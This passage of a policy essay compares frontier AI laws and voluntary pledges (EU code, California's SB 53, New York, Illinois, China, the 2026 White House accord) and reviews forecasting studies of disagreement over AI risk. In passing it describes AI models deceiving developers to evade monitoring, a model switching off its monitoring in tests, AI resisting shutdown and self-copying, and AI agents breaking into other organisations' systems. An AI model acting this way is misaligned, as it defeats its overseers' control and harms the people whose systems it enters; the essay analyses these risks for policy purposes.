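| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Write a framework with tiers of risk, review it every year and report serious incidents, some within two days | New models since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
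| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a detailed framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | From the start of 2027 |

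The EU code is formally voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding. Companies that don't follow the code can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Zhang and colleagues describe the New York law as nearly identical to California's, with higher fines for repeat offences. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require such audits. There is no comprehensive federal law, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary.

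California's SB 53 writes two of the three Seoul promises into law by requiring developers to publish a framework and describe the thresholds they use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so the law does not make those thresholds easier to compare.

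The promise not to deploy dangerous models fared worse. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own safety framework, but it lets the company change the framework and does not ban the release of dangerous models. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing any model that can carry out a major cyberattack unaided, and its newest model can. If the company releases the model anyway, it breaks the law and faces a fine of up to $1 million. If it first rewrites the framework to allow release "with safeguards", it only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

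The EU code comes closer to the original promise because its signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

Bargaining weakened California's SB 53 much as it had weakened the Paris statement, but the legislature kept a public record of the changes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists those made to meet opponents' concerns. Legislators removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Under the final text, a company must report the theft of its model weights as a critical incident only if somebody is hurt. Illinois has since adopted independent audits.

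Even so, these laws do something no summit declaration has done, because a company that ignores its framework can now be fined for it.

### Did legislators copy the companies?

A sceptic would say that legislators took the idea from the companies and that the summit had little to do with it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) points out that three companies had detailed frameworks before Seoul, and the Seoul text largely asked other companies to imitate them. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the text as a commitment to "make responsible scaling policies", which is Anthropic's name for its own framework.

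The wording of SB 53 supports the sceptic. Its findings, the opening section in which legislators explain why they acted, do not mention Seoul. The legislators wrote that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice" but that not all of them reported enough.

The dates also weaken the case that the summit led to these laws. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, three months before the companies made their pledge. EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval on the same day as the pledge, so the Act's duties for the most capable models cannot have come from the pledge. By the test applied to the governments' own promises, the case's weak points are the missing citation and the likelihood that some law would have passed anyway.

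The Seoul pledges probably led more companies to publish frameworks. Without them, legislators in 2025 could have pointed to frameworks at three companies instead of twelve. Those three were among the leading developers, so the phrase "industry best practice" might have appeared in the law anyway. But a bill is easier to defend when it requires a document that Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have already published.

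Legislators also added rules that were not in the Seoul text. SB 53, for example, protects whistleblowers and prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The laws have also influenced the companies, with mixed results. In March 2026 Anthropic added provisional tiers for harmful manipulation, a danger that the EU code covers, to its compliance framework. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning its schedule with "regulatory obligations". California and the EU both require a yearly review, so Microsoft seems to have weakened its voluntary promise to match the legal minimum.

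### The report that mattered was Californian

SB 53 owes much more to an expert report than to the pledges. After vetoing SB 1047, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, convened a group of researchers to propose an alternative. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reported that Wiener added the safety protocols to SB 53 the next month.

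In the bill's findings, legislators credited the group with "sound principles for policy", and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The report also gave Newsom, who had rejected one safety bill, a reason to sign another. The group had to persuade only one government, which had requested the report.

The International AI Safety Report's influence is harder to see. The committee's analysis uses it as background, lists its three groups of risk (malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks) and quotes its account of the evidence dilemma. The law's findings warn of "catastrophic risks from both malicious uses and malfunctions", naming two of those groups. This wording may have come from the international report directly or through the Californian one.

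It would go too far to say that the law's categories of incident come from the international report. SB 53 has four:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and people are hurt or killed.
- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and people are hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

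The committee does not connect this list to the three groups, and the list does not follow them. The international report probably helped legislators describe the problem, while the definitions probably came from bargaining over the bill.

In Europe, the report had a route into regulation through Bengio himself, who was also among the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code, according to the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). The code singles out four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The international report covers all four, but company frameworks covered most of them too, so the overlap is weak evidence of where the drafters got the list.

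### Did China borrow the three groups?

China's AI Safety Governance Framework also sorts risks into three groups, but they do not appear to come from the international report. Zhang and colleagues list them as inherent, application-based and societal risks. Inherent risks come from the technology itself and application-based ones from its use, so a malfunction could belong to either group. The framework's first version came out in September 2024, when only the interim edition of the international report existed. Some specific risks do appear in both documents, above all weapons and loss of control, and the 2025 update of the Chinese framework added preventing loss of control as a principle.

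The framework is non-binding guidance. China's binding rules have been in force since August 2023, before the first AI summit. They require providers of public chatbots and similar services to pass a security assessment before release, avoid discrimination, respect individual rights and uphold "core socialist values".

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, promising to test their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

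### Which dangers reached the statute book?

The Seoul pledge covered severe risks, and the state laws that resemble it cover catastrophic ones. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

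The present harms were left out at different stages. The good practices the companies promised in Seoul also included helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, but SB 53 has no equivalent. The California report discussed disinformation, bias and lost jobs as well as biological misuse and loss of control, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Of these, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes only biological misuse and loss of control.

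The effect is clear from the three incidents that two imaginary delegations argued about earlier, when they had to define a "serious" one:

| Incident | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| A model switches off its monitoring during internal tests | Perhaps, if it used deception, the test was not designed to provoke this, and the risk of catastrophe had materially grown |
| A benefits agency's simple model wrongly stops payments to 3,000 families | No |
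| Criminals use a frontier model to shut down a hospital's computers | Probably not, because people were directing the attack |

Both delegations wanted to count the attack on the hospital, but SB 53 probably wouldn't require anyone to report it to the office that monitors dangerous models. A company could still report it voluntarily, and the police would investigate the crime in any case.

Supporters of SB 53 can reply, much as the British hosts did at Bletchley, that existing laws deal with the other harms. A narrow law was also easier to pass, which mattered after the veto of SB 1047. EU law covers more kinds of harm, but its rules on uses such as recruitment did not come from the Seoul pledge, and those are the rules the EU has postponed.

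China's priorities are nearly the reverse of California's. Its binding rules cover content, discrimination and individual rights, while its warnings about weapons and loss of control appear mainly in guidance. Two governments can therefore recognize the same dangers but pass laws about different ones.

### The New Delhi pledges

At the February 2026 summit, companies made another set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These concern data on how people use AI and the testing of models in more languages. They reflect that summit's emphasis on access and do not require companies to set any thresholds.

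They are still useful to governments that felt left out of the earlier pledges. Data on use could give the jobs observatories something to measure, since a labour ministry cannot easily find out whether accountants in Nairobi use AI to check their work or to replace their juniors. Testing in more languages addresses the complaint that a model that passes tests in London can still fail in Kano. It could also help prevent catastrophes by revealing whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English agrees to it in Hausa.

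No law yet clearly reflects either promise. SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a new model supports, but not to report how well the safeguards work in each.

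## Does new evidence bring the parties closer together?

Better evidence might bring governments as different as California's and China's closer together, because it can settle what AI systems do and how often they fail. It is much less likely to settle which danger governments should spend money on first, and it cannot settle who has the right to make the rules.

The most careful test of whether new evidence brings the parties closer involved forecasters, not governments. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies how people make predictions, had people who worried about AI catastrophe work for two months with people who doubted it would happen. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

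### Eight weeks of argument

In the spring of 2023, researchers recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven were "concerned" about AI and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also paid for the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were specialists.

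All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

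| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the debate explains little of the change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they had done so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. These three treated that attention as evidence that the world was safer, so they would have reason to raise their estimates again if they later decided that the summits had achieved little.

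Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. The sceptics in the collaboration studied AI safety for about two working weeks, and their views barely changed, which casts doubt on the popular explanation that sceptics know too little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, did find that those who knew least about AI safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the subject may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to study it.

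### Why facts closed so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates most. They concentrated on questions that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

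An invented example helps explain why the figure is so small. A worried researcher puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Testers will report in 2030 on whether AI can copy itself and resist shutdown. The researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that they will find this ability, and the sceptic thinks the chance is 20%.

| | Researcher | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
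| Today | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| Testers find the ability | 30% | 4.2% | 25.8 points |
| Testers do not find it | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 points |

If the testers find the ability, the sceptic more than quadruples her estimate. The researcher raises his as well, so the gap in percentage points grows, but the ratio of his estimate to hers falls from 25 to about seven. The more practical question for a government is whether the sceptic's estimate is now high enough for her to pay for precautions.

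The sceptics' estimates of the risk may already have been high enough to justify action. Many sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both were "too damn high". Even the group's median estimate of 0.12% implies 9.6 million expected deaths if the catastrophe would kill eight billion people. So people may need much less agreement about probabilities than they suppose to agree on a measure. However, this reasoning works only for those who accept multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss, and many officials don't.

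The concerned participants would learn most from progress in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Commonly debated topics, such as AI's effects on the economy in the next few years, would not change either group's views much.

These differences reflected two views of how the world changes. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human thinking in nearly all economically useful fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent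 ones.

The groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The concerned put the chance of at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The outcomes included extinction, the death of half of humanity and a collapse in well-being. A disagreement about timing still matters to a finance minister, who has good reason to postpone spending on a danger four centuries away.

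*Why They Disagree* (2025) came to a similar conclusion by analysing arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, where the disputes were mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. New evidence could help settle such disputes, since events can prove a forecast wrong. But podcast guests don't have to divide a budget or protect an industry, so the conflicts of value and interest that separate governments would rarely come up there.

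The collaboration was small, and its organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly. Officials with milder views might shift their views more. The journal version, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in 2025, but the debate took place in 2023, before most of today's evidence existed.

### What forecasters think now

Some of that evidence went against the sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the first 38 questions from a larger forecasting tournament that the institute had run in 2022 with 169 participants. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average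 chance of 9.7% to what actually happened, and specialists had given 24.6%.

However, the result does not show that the specialists are right about catastrophe. A forecaster can badly underestimate how fast AI improves at mathematics and still be right that it will not kill everyone. Over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, the groups were about equally accurate. Participants who made better predictions about the near future were no more or less worried about the distant future.

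Superforecasters have since raised their estimates of how much AI will matter. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them fell by about half in nine months, a far greater narrowing than the 2023 debate produced.

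But an important technology need not be dangerous, and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey conducted in May and June 2026, asked directly whether AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

| Group | Median chance of such an event by 2050 |
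|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 70% |
| AI experts | 62% |
| General public | 35% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035, so they put the chance of one in the next nine years at roughly one in three. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

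Agreement about a disaster of this size could be enough for many laws. California's SB 53, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by a similar number of victims. The two groups may still disagree about extinction. The institute's summary gives only the experts' estimates for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it advances rapidly. The evidence now arriving about the speed of progress could therefore change their estimates fivefold.

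### The same evidence, different worries

Official scientific reports have also moved towards a common description of the dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's report cover many of the same risks, although Yoshua Bengio had a leading role in both. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* could also draw on more real cases than the previous year's edition. Companies' security analyses indicated that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks. China, India, Kenya and Britain were among the governments that nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, although they rank the dangers very differently.

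People who accept the same evidence can still worry about different parts of it. Just before the UN's Geneva dialogue in July 2026, Kawamori interviewed the co-chairs of the scientific panel and of the dialogue for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, had just published the same report. Bengio said science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, while Ressa called the spread of lies an "information Armageddon". Of the dialogue's co-chairs, El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, spoke of countries that still lack basic connections, and Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said developing countries feared falling so far behind that they could never catch up.

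None of the four disputed another's facts. The interviews are only a rough guide to their priorities, because they were answering a journalist's questions rather than deciding how to divide a budget. But if the panel's two co-chairs can sign the same report and still have such different worries, governments have little reason to expect that a better report would lead them to rank the risks the same way.

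### When a feared harm happened

In 2026, AI agents got into computer systems belonging to other organisations, a danger that had until then appeared mostly in laboratory tests. The best-known case was a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI argue that the company cannot use the incident's autonomy as an excuse. The breach was both a present harm and a small example of what people mean by losing control of AI, so it interested both sides of the old argument. It also resembled the real-world demonstrations that the sceptics of 2023 had said would change their minds.

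The American government, which had preferred to talk about opportunity in Paris, did change its position. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the accord. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' "capabilities and alignment", prevent models from hacking into systems, and accept independent audits and reviews by a committee of their boards.

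The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on some in early December with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, explains:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form a team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
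| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee |

Outsiders can check most of these pledges, which was not true of the New Delhi declaration. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December date just by signing a contract with an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it.

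The incidents were probably not the only cause. Some developers had been asking for a slower pace, and the most vocal was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After the meeting he said that AI had "very real risks" and that ways to address them were still under discussion. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said innovation and safety did not conflict. Both signed the same text, and its main commitments required neither man to give up his view, since the companies did not promise to slow down.

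### Did America's priorities change?

The administration added safety to its policy without putting it ahead of growth. On the day of the accord, Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

The administration's choice of officials suggests that it is thinking mainly of national security. An intelligence chief leads the task force. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. The response does more to address hacking than chatbots that harm children or software that discriminates. The incidents moved hacking, the present harm most closely related to national security, higher on the American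 list of concerns.

Americans who had seen the same incidents still disagreed about the remedy. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but said it left questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the broadcaster NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Both can accept every fact about the Hugging Face breach and still disagree about the remedy, because they differ over whether companies can be trusted to supervise themselves.

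New evidence can even undo an agreement. An earlier House of Representatives report on AI set out principles and proposals for laws. Speaker Mike Johnson said these had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, and that consensus had proved elusive. His argument is convenient for a party whose president opposes federal legislation, since it can be used to justify delay whenever a newer model is expected.

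### Who should act?

The accord is between one government and six American companies. Foreign governments have no part in it, even though their citizens use the models and a badly controlled agent can reach a computer in any country.

Chinese experts have drawn a very different conclusion from similar dangers. Zeng and colleagues argued in November 2025 that AI's risks cross borders and are hard to contain with national rules, so the world needs a system centred on the UN. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and staff from Alibaba and Tencent contributed. Their report came before the incidents of 2026, so it cannot show how Beijing reacted to them. It does show that experts in China and officials in Washington can both fear uncontrolled AI and still want different institutions to deal with it.

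One country's response to a danger can also deepen another's fear of exclusion. On 12 June 2026 the US government used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. An American official could defend this as a precaution to keep a powerful tool from an enemy. A Kenyan bank that relied on one of the models to find flaws in its own software would have lost it overnight, while attackers could have kept using other models. Stronger evidence that a model is dangerous therefore strengthens both the case for restricting it and other countries' reasons to want a model of their own.

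This helps explain the arguments in September, when Finland and Norway called for testing before release, Pakistan warned against gatekeeping, and Britain chose the G20 to seek common principles. These governments were arguing less about whether frontier AI is dangerous than about which body should deal with it and who would take part.

A single government can act without settling that argument. In the 2026 survey, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June directive did not count because the models were already public. Forecasters who expected a restriction to come later thought companies' voluntary restraint would take its place. The White House is now trying roughly that approach.

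The audits could still help governments that have no say in the accord. A ministry in Nairobi that cannot test a frontier model itself would learn a lot from an independent report on whether the model stays within its permissions. But none of the five dated commitments requires a company to share such a report with anyone abroad.
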